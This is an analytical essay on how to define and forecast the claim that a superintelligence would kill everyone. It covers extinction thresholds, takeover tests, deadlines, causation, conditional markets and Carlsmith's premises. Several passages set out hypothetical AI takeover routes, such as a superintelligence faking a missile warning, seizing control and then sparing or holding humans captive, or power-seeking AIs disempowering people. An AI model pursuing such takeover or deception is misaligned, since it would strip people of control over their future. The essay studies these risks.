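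**A panel named in advance** could separately score how closely a system's techniques and its makers' understanding resemble those of September 2025, with a threshold written into the question. This preserves the meaning of "remotely like" better than a list or a date does. But two groups of experts might disagree about the AI-aligned model even with the same evidence, so the question should specify whether an AI's understanding counts.

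A list would work best for defining which techniques count as current, and a panel for judging how well AI systems are understood. Both would use the book's publication date as the point of comparison. The panel could rate the leading developers' systems every year instead of waiting for a superintelligence. If a superintelligence then killed everyone before the next rating, its developer's most recent rating could stand.

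## What counts as everyone dying, by when, and from what cause?

Once judges agree that someone has built a superintelligence with current methods, they have to check the book's prediction that everyone will die. To do that, they need to know how many survivors would make the prediction false, how long to wait, and how large a part AI must play in the deaths.

### How many survivors?

In the strict biological sense, extinction means that no human is left alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even a catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. Whether the forecast came true could therefore depend on whether a single submarine crew was still alive. Karger's tournament avoided this problem by treating humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left.

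Metaculus uses a looser standard in its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019). An event is a catastrophe if it cuts the human population by at least 10% within five years, and a near extinction if the population also falls by at least 95% within 25 years. The series asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will be a near extinction. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also asked about an outcome between the two, the death of more than 60% of humans within five years.

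With about 8.2 billion people alive today, the thresholds leave room for very different numbers of survivors:

| Outcome | Threshold | Most people who could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Strict extinction | No living humans | 0 |
| Extinction in Karger's tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people | 4,999 |
| Near extinction | 95% fall within 25 years | About 410 million |
| Majority death | More than 60% dead within five years | About 3.3 billion |
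| Catastrophe | 10% fall within five years | About 7.4 billion |
| AI takeover | Humans cannot take back control | Everyone |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of potential | Everyone |

A near extinction could leave more people alive than now live in the United States, so it is a poor substitute for "everyone". The 5,000 threshold is much closer to the book's meaning, and judges could apply it without confirming that no one survived anywhere.

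"Catastrophic" can also mean far less than any of these. In MIT's expert survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it covers more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or more than $100 billion in damage.

The last two rows differ from the others in more than degree, because a takeover might kill nobody, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might leave the survivors fully in control.

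### Why broad outcomes resist criteria

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys ways to define existential catastrophe, the broadest outcome. Defining it as human extinction is inadequate because the species will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and because a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be about as bad. She also thinks it shouldn't matter whether humans or some equally valuable successors inherit the future, so she considers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". On that definition, an AI could kill every human without causing an existential catastrophe, as long as the AI was sentient.

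Another approach counts any event that destroys most of the value of humanity's future. But nobody living under a new dictatorship could be sure that it qualified, because it might collapse in 50 years. Greaves therefore turns to expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In a simple version of this definition, V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is a large fraction such as 90%. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

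$$E[V]-E[V\mid C] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V]-E[V\mid X]\bigr).$$

Suppose humanity's prospects are now worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A dictatorship takes over, life under it is worth nothing, and there is a 1% chance that people will overthrow it and recover the full 100. The expected value falls from 100 to 1. The loss of 99 is more than 90, so the takeover qualifies. A judge who put the chance of overthrow at 20% would calculate a loss of only 80 and rule the other way. (Greaves prefers a more complicated version, in which merely discovering that a catastrophe has happened doesn't count as another one.)

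If humanity's "potential" in Bostrom's definition means the best future still possible, the dictatorship would not count at all, because its 1% chance of escape leaves that future open. Greaves concludes that any workable meaning of "potential" leads back to expected value.

A clairvoyant would know whether the dictatorship would fall, but couldn't say how much a life under it was worth or how large a "large fraction" is. Ordinary observers wouldn't even know whether it would fall. In another of Greaves's examples, an AI-backed dictatorship is permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else keeps hoping for a successful revolt.

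The Forecasting Research Institute ran into the same difficulty in 2023, when it brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were skeptical of the danger. The team wanted to stay close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviews with experts, it still had no satisfactory criteria for that phrase or for "unrecoverable dystopia", so it dropped both. Rosenberg and colleagues instead counted extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which required one of two things to begin before 2100 and last for at least a million years without a break:

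- annual world output below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, roughly 1% of its level that year
- a human population below one million

Someone who could see the future could apply these numbers, but no human judge could wait to see whether a collapse lasted. A bigger weakness is that they leave out a populous, prosperous world that AI controls. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris's at Redwood Research, told the team that its definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He expected the economy to boom afterward and at least some humans to stay alive.

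Elsewhere in the project, the team did try to measure dystopia by asking whether people's average rating of their own lives would fall below 4 out of 10. A survey could settle that question, but people living comfortably under AI rule might rate their lives an 8, so this measure would also miss that world.

### A test for takeover

In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". It concedes that this definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. The definition might cover a future in which people gladly followed the advice of AIs that had their interests at heart, or one in which people gradually merged with machines.

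Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This test is about power, so it works even if the AIs treat everyone well. On its own, it would also count AIs that people had deliberately and wisely put in charge. Greenblatt therefore agreed that the definition should cover only AIs that nobody intended as successors, or that the people responsible would later regret appointing.

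His test is better than the displacement question because it separates control from influence. Judges would still have to infer what AIs could do from observable facts, such as who commands the armed forces and whether anyone can shut down the data centers.

Policymakers haven't settled on a definition either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compare official definitions of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as having no clear path to regaining control, but the European Union's code of practice for AI developers doesn't necessarily imply that it is irreversible. A US Senate bill includes any AI that "deviates from rules" set by its designers, which could describe an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues sort scenarios by severity and persistence, but they leave human disempowerment out of their scale because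 it is too uncertain.

Sienicki and Sienicki propose treating existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment. Each needs its own evidence, because a process that wrecks the world economy might not kill everyone, and people can be healthy and rich without any say in their future. The endpoints can also overlap, so forecasters can't simply combine separate estimates. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction after some AI disaster, a 70% chance of avoiding collapse, and a 60% chance of avoiding disempowerment. Multiplying these gives a 34% chance of avoiding all three, which is correct if the outcomes are independent. If every extinction is also a collapse and every collapse is also a loss of control, the chance is 60%. If no two of them ever happen together, it is 10%.

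This approach makes it easier to tell which outcome a forecaster means. It doesn't settle whether a collapse is permanent, since a society that hasn't recovered by a given date might still recover later. Sienicki and Sienicki also don't propose a numerical threshold for collapse.

### Would a takeover kill everyone?

Greenblatt described several ways in which AIs could take over and leave people alive:

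- **Cheap kindness:** AIs kill billions while seizing control, but then give the survivors perhaps a billionth of all available resources. That would be enough to support an enormous population.
- **Useful allies:** AIs work with a powerful country. While they are weak, mass killing would offend the humans they depend on, and once they are strong, they have no need to kill anyone.
- **Peaceful competition:** AIs gain legal rights and respect most human property, but gradually earn most of the world's wealth and power.
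- **Captivity:** AIs keep people alive for purposes of their own and force them to do things they never agreed to.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of argument on If Anyone Builds It, the book's companion website. They think an AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some goal, and that humanity would die in the process. They consider it a distraction to debate ever narrower exceptions while the danger approaches.

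This is a good reply to someone who treats captivity as a reason to relax, but it doesn't show that the exceptions are narrow. Greenblatt's argument is that an AI would have to give up very little to keep people alive. Even if it wanted nearly everything on Earth, it could still spare a small fraction of what it took from the rest of the universe. Whether such an AI would care about humans even slightly is unresolved.

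The authors think nearly every AI takeover would end in extinction, so on their view it hardly affects the forecast whether the question asks about "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". Greenblatt thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI, and if he is right, the choice matters a lot.

A question that tests the book's claim has to be about extinction. Also asking forecasters about AI takeover would show how much of a low extinction forecast comes from expecting AI to be safe, and how much from expecting it to take over but leave people alive.

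### Captives, frozen people and digital successors

Captives count as alive. If an AI keeps 10,000 people in a reserve, the extinction question should therefore resolve no, even though the outcome is terrible, while the takeover question would resolve yes.

Frozen people are harder to classify. In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, AIs kill nearly everyone but preserve a moderate number of people at very low temperatures, and later restore a human population. Whether those people are dead depends on whether anyone ever revives them, which judges couldn't know at the deadline. The simplest rule is to count people as alive only if their bodies are functioning on that date, so frozen people would count as dead even if an AI revived them a century later. Few forecasters are likely to put much probability on this scenario, so the rule should rarely change anyone's answer.

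Rosenberg and colleagues set a useful precedent for handling digital successors. They define a human as a biological creature that meets at least one of three conditions: descent from the humans of 2022 through live births, the ability to have viable offspring with them, or recognition as a member of the genus *Homo* by at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors. But they don't count it as an existential catastrophe if all humans choose to become digital.

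The exception should depend on consent. If an AI scans people's brains against their will and destroys their bodies, those people should count as dead, however accurate the copies are. An AI that merely regards itself as humanity's heir shouldn't count as a survivor either. The case is harder if a superintelligence persuades everyone to upload, because a panel would have to decide whether they chose freely.

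### How long to wait

One forecaster in the 2023 project, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, wondered why an AI that could live forever would hurry to kill people when it could sterilize them and wait. The moderator suggested that it might hurry because the expansion of the universe puts more resources out of reach every year, and because humans who had built one such AI might build a rival. Another participant thought an AI in a hurry for resources would leave Earth quickly, since nearly all resources are elsewhere.

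These arguments make a quick extinction plausible, but they don't rule out a slow one, and the deadline determines whether a slow one counts. Suppose someone builds the first superintelligence in January 2040:

| What happens | Within one year | Within five years | By the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone in eight months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The AI cooperates for three years, then kills everyone in the fourth | No | Yes | Yes |
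| The AI sterilizes everyone in the first year, and the last people die around 2150 | No | No | No |

One year is too short for the book's claim, because an AI might need longer to build factories and robots that could replace human workers. A fixed calendar date would give a system built in 2040 more than 60 years to kill everyone but one built in January 2098 less than three, so the forecast would resolve no for the patient AI in the second row if it were built that late. Five years from the system's completion is a fairer rule, and Metaculus uses the same period in its question about extinction after AGI.

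A world in which everyone has been sterilized would not count as extinction under any of the three deadlines. It would not meet even the 10% threshold at first, because about 0.8% of people die each year, so without births the population would fall by only about 4% in the first five years. A question could count extinction as soon as nobody is able to have children, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating this as completed extinction, since someone might find a treatment. A separate question about whether births have stopped worldwide could be resolved without guessing whether a treatment will be found.

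Asking the same people about both five years and 25 years would show how much probability they assign to delayed killings. The longer period is closer to a claim with no deadline, but it can end after the question resolves. Metaculus has scheduled its question about a 95% fall in population to resolve in June 2101, when a catastrophe that began in 2095 would still have most of its 25 years left.

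The question must also specify which system starts the five-year period. The first superintelligence might be harmless, while a much stronger one built seven years later kills everyone. If the five years run only from the first system, the question resolves no, even though the book's claim covers any superintelligence. Starting a new five-year period with each system would fix this, but it would keep the question open for much longer.

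### What counts as AI's doing

Rosenberg and colleagues used a "but for" test. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel believes that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) instead asks whether a global catastrophe will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". A question could also require AI to be the "proximate cause", meaning the most direct one. Four borderline cases show how much these wordings differ:

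- **Misaligned AI:** a superintelligence with harmless goals designs a crop treatment that unexpectedly poisons everyone. Its goals were fine, but its work was fatal.
- **People using AI:** a cult asks a superintelligence for a lethal virus, and it obeys.
- **War over AI:** a country fears a rival's new superintelligence and starts a nuclear war to destroy it. No AI takes part.
- **Proximate cause:** a misaligned superintelligence fakes a missile warning, and governments launch their nuclear weapons.

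| Case | "But for" test | AI failure | Proximate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned crops | Yes | Probably | Disputed |
| Cult's virus | Yes | Disputed | Probably not |
| War over AI | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Faked warning | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The "proximate cause" wording is the worst of the three for this claim. It could exclude the faked warning case, in which an AI deliberately brings about everyone's death, because nuclear weapons are the direct cause. It could also exclude a case in which an AI cuts off the food supply and people starve.

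The "but for" test has the opposite fault: it counts too much. Blake thought AI would be so widespread by 2100 that it would probably play a major part in almost any disaster that killed most of humanity, other than an asteroid impact. If so, the test would exclude very little. It would also count deaths caused by a weaker AI that existed alongside a superintelligence.

A better rule for the book's claim is to count a case if everyone would have survived had the superintelligence taken no action. This includes the poisoned crops, the cult's virus and the faked warning, but excludes the war, in which people react to the system's existence and the system does nothing. The virus is the most debatable inclusion because it makes "everyone will die" true but gives little support to the book's argument, which is about AIs pursuing goals that nobody intended.

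Forecasters should therefore estimate misuse separately. When Rosenberg and colleagues split extinction by 2100 into misuse, deliberate killing by AI and accidental killing by AI, the worried group considered deliberate killing by far the most likely, but the skeptics considered misuse slightly more likely than either of the others.

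## What does the "if" mean in a forecast?

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, someone warns a friend, "Don't drink that, you'll die," which implies "If you drink that, you'll die." If the friend puts the vial down, whether the warning was true depends on how a listener understands that "if". The book's claim raises the same difficulty if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

Logic textbooks use the material conditional, which is false only when the "if" part happens and the "then" part doesn't. On this reading, the warning counts as true because the friend didn't drink, even if the vial held water. Forecasters usually mean a conditional probability, which here is how likely death is among the possibilities in which the friend drinks. That forecast can't be scored once the friend puts the vial down. A counterfactual is about what would have happened if the friend had drunk it, and a chemist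 could still find that out by testing the liquid.

The material conditional is a poor reading of the book's claim because it is true whenever nobody builds a superintelligence. Clara gives a 10% chance that someone builds one and a 90% chance that it would then kill everyone. The material conditional is false only in the 1% of her futures where someone builds one and people survive, so she would give it 99%. Ben, with the two numbers reversed, would give it 19%.

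Nobody arguing about the book means this, but a carelessly written question can have a similar fault. If the rules end with "otherwise, this resolves no", a future in which nobody builds a superintelligence counts against the claim. Forecasters then estimate the chance that someone builds one and everyone dies, which is 9% for both Ben and Clara.

The difference between a conditional probability and a counterfactual is easier to miss. Philosophers often illustrate it with a pair of sentences adapted from Ernest Adams. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is almost certain, because somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is doubtful, because it requires another assassin to have been ready. To judge the first sentence, we keep the fact that Kennedy was killed and revise our belief about who did it, as we do with a conditional probability.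 To judge the second, which is a counterfactual, we imagine a different course of events in which Kennedy might have survived.

### Bets with a refund

Write B for "someone builds a superintelligence" and C for "it causes a catastrophe". As long as B has some chance of happening, the conditional probability of C given B is

$$P(C\mid B)=\frac{P(B \text{ and } C)}{P(B)}.$$

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained this number through a bet that the parties call off if the condition fails. Suppose a contract costs x dollars. It pays $1 if B and C both happen, pays nothing if B happens without C, and refunds the x dollars if B never happens. (Take C to be a catastrophe that leaves people alive to settle the bet.) The price is fair if it equals the average payout:

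$$x = P(B \text{ and } C)\times 1 + P(\text{not } B)\times x.$$

Moving the last term to the left gives x × P(B) = P(B and C), which is the formula above. Because of the refund, two people can agree on a fair price even if they disagree about whether anyone will build a superintelligence.

Metaculus applies the same idea to scores when it annuls a question, and Manifold returns the play money. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) describes a version for choosing between options, where the organizers run a market on each one and cancel all trades on those they don't choose. A platform can also avoid refunds by running ordinary markets on "B" and on "B and C". If these trade at 50 cents and 25 cents, the implied probability of C given B is 50%.

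### Careless and careful worlds

Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. A careless world has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence and, if it does, a 60% chance of catastrophe. For a careful world the chances are 20% and 10%. Out of 100 possible worlds:

| | Worlds | Build it | Build it and suffer a catastrophe | Catastrophes if every world had to build it |
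|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50 | 40 | 24 | 30 |
| Careful | 50 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 25 | 35 |

Catastrophe follows in 25 of the 50 worlds that build a superintelligence, so its conditional probability is 50%. If something forced every world to build one, the probability of catastrophe would be 35%. The material conditional has a probability of 75%, because it is false only in the 25 worlds out of 100 that build a superintelligence safely.

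The 50% and the 35% differ because building is evidence of carelessness. Of the 50 worlds that build, 40 are careless, so learning that a world has built a superintelligence should raise the probability that the world is careless from 50% to 80%. If every world is forced to build, that probability stays at 50%, because careful worlds build too. Statisticians write the forced version as P(C | do(B)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

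Whether 35% is the right risk figure depends on the decision. A ban that worked everywhere would stop 50 projects, 25 of which would have ended in catastrophe, so the 50% is the better guide to what a ban would prevent. An order to build would add 50 projects, 40 of them in careful worlds, and only 10 of the 50 would end in catastrophe. A government that knows its world is careful faces a risk of 10%, so it should use neither figure. The 35% also depends on careful worlds staying careful when someone forces them to build, which is doubtful.

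The methods clause narrows the gap. If being careless means relying on today's methods and understanding, the book's claim concerns only the careless row, where both probabilities are 60%. Shlegeris's former view, that someone will build superintelligence in a world much like today's, amounts to saying that nearly all the builders are in that row. Other differences between worlds, such as how many companies are racing, would still matter.

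### Can a conditional market measure cause and effect?

In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that conditional markets have the same weakness as medical studies that only observe people. At the time, a play-money market gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other markets implied 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have thought a no-fly zone would lead to clashes with Russian planes. But the gap could also have come from what a declaration would reveal about NATO's leaders alone, namely that they were aggressive and likely to take other risks.

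*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which Dynomight dates to 2015, made the general point earlier. In its example, the chance of a nuclear attack is 1/3 if one candidate wins a presidential election and 1/4 if the other wins, even though the choice of president doesn't affect the risk.

The same problem appears in Manifold's *will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, which asks about the period before 2100 under several conditions. Traders gave 45% if people shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050, and 13% if they didn't. The sensible explanation is that a shutdown would be evidence that AIs had begun to seek power. If the prices instead showed cause and effect, leaving power-seeking AIs running would make everyone safer.

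Much of the argument concerns futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies with conditional markets. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision, contrary to what some people hope. Its example uses two coins, with contracts on each that pay $1 if that coin lands heads. The organizers will toss the coin whose contracts cost more and refund everyone who bet on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails.

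Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a contract on coin B can be worth more because other traders might discover whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, they will bid the contract's price up and the buyer will win. If it always lands tails, they will bid the price down and the buyer will get a refund.

Hanson replied that prices will settle on whichever version of the conditional wins bets, and that decision makers should want the same version. This doesn't establish that the price equals the causal probability. Another commenter argued that the distortion mostly affects options the market is unlikely to choose. For example, someone might pay too much for a contract on amputating a cancer patient's leg because they expect a refund unless new scans show that amputation is the best treatment. But they would sell if their bids might cause the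 operation. If the commenter is right, a market could still choose the best option while giving misleading probabilities for the others. That would help someone choosing a treatment, but the book's claim depends on the probability itself.

Dynomight's most reliable remedy is randomization. The decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. On a 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision maker chooses freely. On a 20, the bets stand and the decision maker flips a coin to choose, so the choice reveals nothing about the world. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a 2014 result that forecasters do best by being honest if and only if the decision maker gives every option some chance of random selection and enlarges the scores for unlikely choices to compensate.

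Nobody should decide at random whether to build a superintelligence, so this remedy is unavailable. Question writers can instead ask about careless and careful worlds separately, which would recover the 60% and the 10%. Dynomight is wary of this approach because the questions must cover everything that affects both the decision to build and the danger. Individual forecasters can report both a conditional and a causal probability, but nobody will ever be able to score the causal one.

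A market that governments based decisions on would create another distortion. Suppose they allowed companies to build a superintelligence only while the market price implied a chance of catastrophe below 10%. A trader who thought the chance was 40% would have little reason to bet on it. If she convinced the other traders, the price would rise, governments would block the project, and she would only get her money back. The price could therefore stay too low even if many traders were worried.

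### Paying people to change a number

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made the first large attempt to pay for analysis that changed a conditional probability of this kind. Its contest asked how likely humanity was to "go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential" through loss of control of AGI, if someone developed AGI by 2070. Beckstead, who announced the contest, put the probability at 15%. A published analysis that moved it down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million.

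The thresholds required stronger evidence for pessimism than for optimism. By Bayes' rule, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 15% to 7% takes evidence about 2.3 times as likely if no catastrophe will happen as if one will. Raising it from 15% to 35% takes evidence that favors catastrophe by a factor of about 3.1. For the largest prizes, the factors were 5.7 and 17.

The question had no deadline for the catastrophe, and its outcome covered much more than everyone dying. Its definition of AGI was roughly AI that could do any human's job for $25 an hour or less, or transform the world as profoundly as such AI would. An AI that drove humanity extinct automatically counted as AGI, so such a catastrophe would always meet the condition.

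The Fund could award the contest's prizes before 2070 because its staff would judge entries by whether they had changed the staff's minds. Entrants couldn't appeal. Beckstead recognized that people might doubt that funders who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject would admit to a mistake, so a panel of superforecasters would independently review some entries and could recommend prizes of $200,000 or more for work the Fund had overlooked. This was a reasonable way for a grantmaker to test its assumptions before spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but a persuasive argument for the wrong number could have won.

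FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest closed, and the Fund's team resigned. Beckstead wrote that it was "very unlikely" that anyone would pay the prizes. The contest therefore did not show whether any argument could change the 15% estimate.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, with $225,000 for six winners and no thresholds to reach. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it drew 135 entries. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to a rebuttal of an argument from evolution that AI will suddenly become dangerous. Most of the winners gave reasons to worry less, but the judges wanted challenges to their own views and didn't endorse every conclusion. The results show which criticisms the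 judges found useful, but their own views changed little.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Beckstead based his 15% partly on a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain:

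$$P(1\text{ to }6)=P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times\cdots\times P(6\mid 1\text{ to }5).$$

Superforecasters later answered the same questions, and Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares their answers with his:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's chain so far | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 80% |
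| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do, say, over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

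Carlsmith rounded his result to 5% and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He warned that the premises weren't precise enough for a prediction market. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%.

The chain shows where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree. The superforecasters were more pessimistic about the first three premises, giving them a combined probability of 42%, compared with his 21%. But they gave the last three a combined probability of only 0.5% if the first three were true, compared with his 25%. Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, so some of this gap is about ethics rather than what will happen.

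The chain also yields a forecast closer in form to the book's claim. If the first two premises are true, Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four imply a 10% chance of catastrophe. The superforecasters separately gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI existed by 2070. That is just below the 7% at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Carlsmith changed his own estimate only somewhat after reading the superforecasters' reasons.

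### The trouble with multiplying

Yudkowsky had objected to estimates of this kind in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, years before Carlsmith's report. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

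Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such results. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely. If six stages each have a 95% chance, the chain has a 74% chance, but a cautious person who gives each stage 80% will get 26%.

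The careless and careful worlds show how the first mistake happens. Someone might correctly give a 50% chance that people build a superintelligence, then picture an average world and give a 35% chance of catastrophe if they build it there. Multiplying these gives 17.5%, but the correct answer is 25%, because the worlds where people build it are more likely to be careless ones.

*Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes the multiple-stage objection to the blogger's five-stage estimate of 2.6%. At one stage, he gives a 30% chance that more sophisticated alignment methods fail after ordinary training has failed. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he expected, so the other methods may be more likely to fail too. Raising the 30% to 60% would double his estimate to 5.2%.

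Defenders of the method reply that the multiplication is correct as long as each probability takes account of the earlier stages. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple stage fallacy" blurs the difference between using stages and misusing them. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style version of the argument, more cautiously calls it a "purported" fallacy.

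Avoiding extreme numbers can make the result too high as well as too low. If six stages each have a 10% chance and a forecaster says 20% for each, the final estimate will be 64 times too high. The objection is therefore strongest against someone who underestimates likely stages, and the two sides disagree about which stages are likely.

Breaking up the opposite outcome can also mislead. TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, points out that an event can seem too likely if someone lists many ways it could happen and overestimates the probability of each. Yudkowsky gives the same warning in Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where he lists 15 ways things could turn out well and notes that a reader has 15 chances to overestimate a story's plausibility.

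Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He made each probability conditional, added an appendix with fewer premises, and worded the argument in terms of things going well. He accepts that his estimate is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without every premise being true. But he adds that using very few premises can make it hard to see how many things have to go wrong. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares still called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low".

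The superforecasters' answers give the objection weak support. Multiplying their median answers for each stage gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole chain. But each median can come from a different person, so the product may not be anyone's forecast. A better test is for one person to estimate the outcome both directly and by multiplying the stages, then look for the stage that explains any gap. The objection justifies this check, but it isn't evidence that the right answer is close to Yudkowsky's.

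### When the condition seems very unlikely

A person who gives superintelligence a 1% chance can still say what would probably happen if someone built it. If they also give a 0.5% chance that someone builds it and causes a catastrophe, their conditional probability is 50%. But few people can reliably tell such small probabilities apart, and if the 0.5% should have been 0.3%, the conditional probability drops to 30%. Market prices have the same problem. If "B" trades at 2 cents and "B and C" at 1 cent, a one-cent rise in the second price moves the conditional probability from 50% to 100%.

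It usually works better to imagine the condition directly, but someone who is sure that language models can't lead to superintelligence then has to imagine having been wrong. Their reasons for expecting the result to be harmless or deadly may depend on the same mistaken picture of AI, so their conditional forecast deserves less trust than one from an equally skilled person who expected the condition to be met. The forecast is still useful. It shows whether they are calm about AI because they think superintelligence would be safe or only because they don't expect it.

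Forecasters also have little incentive to get a conditional forecast right when the condition is unlikely. Under the Brier score, misreporting a probability by 30 points adds 0.09 to the expected penalty if the condition is certain to be met, but only 0.0009 if it has a 1% chance.

Traders have little financial incentive to correct the price of a conditional contract when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and a trader thinks it should cost 40 cents. If the condition is certain to be met, the expected profit is 30 cents. If it has a 1% chance of being met, and the trader gets a refund otherwise, the expected profit is 0.3 cents, a 3% return on money that the market might hold for decades. A commenter on *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* asks why anyone who expects a refund would bother to correct the price.

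Few people have traded on Manifold's conditional market about the population falling below 5,000, where the volume was only 230 units of play money. Its prices are also almost impossible to reconcile. The overall probability has to lie between the probability if a condition is met and the probability if it isn't. The market gives 45% if the shutdown happens and 13% if it doesn't, so the overall probability is at least 13%. It also gives 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall probability is at most 13%. Both pairs of prices can be right only if traders are certain that the shutdown won't happen and that revenue will keep doubling.

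An uncertain condition doesn't always keep traders away. Yudkowsky's market about how AGI might turn out well also starts with an "if" and doesn't close until 2200, but it has 559 traders and a volume of 360,000. People trade play money partly for fun, and the market's well-known author and 15 lively options probably help.

Traders could also use the same money more than once. The discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggests running 1,000 markets and announcing that all but one, chosen at random, will end in refunds. Because only one set of bets will count, traders can stake the same money on all 1,000. Separate questions about a first superintelligence built in the 2030s, the 2040s or the 2050s could work similarly without randomness, since at most one of these conditions can be met. A trader could bet the same dollar on each question, but might still have to wait decades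 to collect.

If forecasters are paid for their time, they don't have to wait for the question to be settled. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report. The contract paid for their answers and written reasons, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

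## Which past cases can the estimate start from?

Skilled forecasters usually begin by asking how often something similar has happened, then adjust for what is different this time. Researchers call the similar cases a reference class, and the frequency of the outcome among them a base rate. Choosing a reference class for the book's claim is hard because nobody has built a superintelligence and people disagree about what resembles one.

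### One driver, several accident rates

Suppose Rosa wants to know her chance of having a car accident this year. In her city, 5% of drivers have one. The figure is 9% for drivers aged 24, Rosa's age, and 2% for people who drive as little as she does. All three figures are accurate and Rosa belongs to all three groups, so she can't tell from the statistics alone which one to use.

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866. Any person or event has countless properties, and so belongs to countless classes. In the twentieth century the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but as a class narrows, it soon contains too few cases. If only three other drivers share Rosa's age, city and mileage, and none of them had an accident, that doesn't mean her risk is zero.

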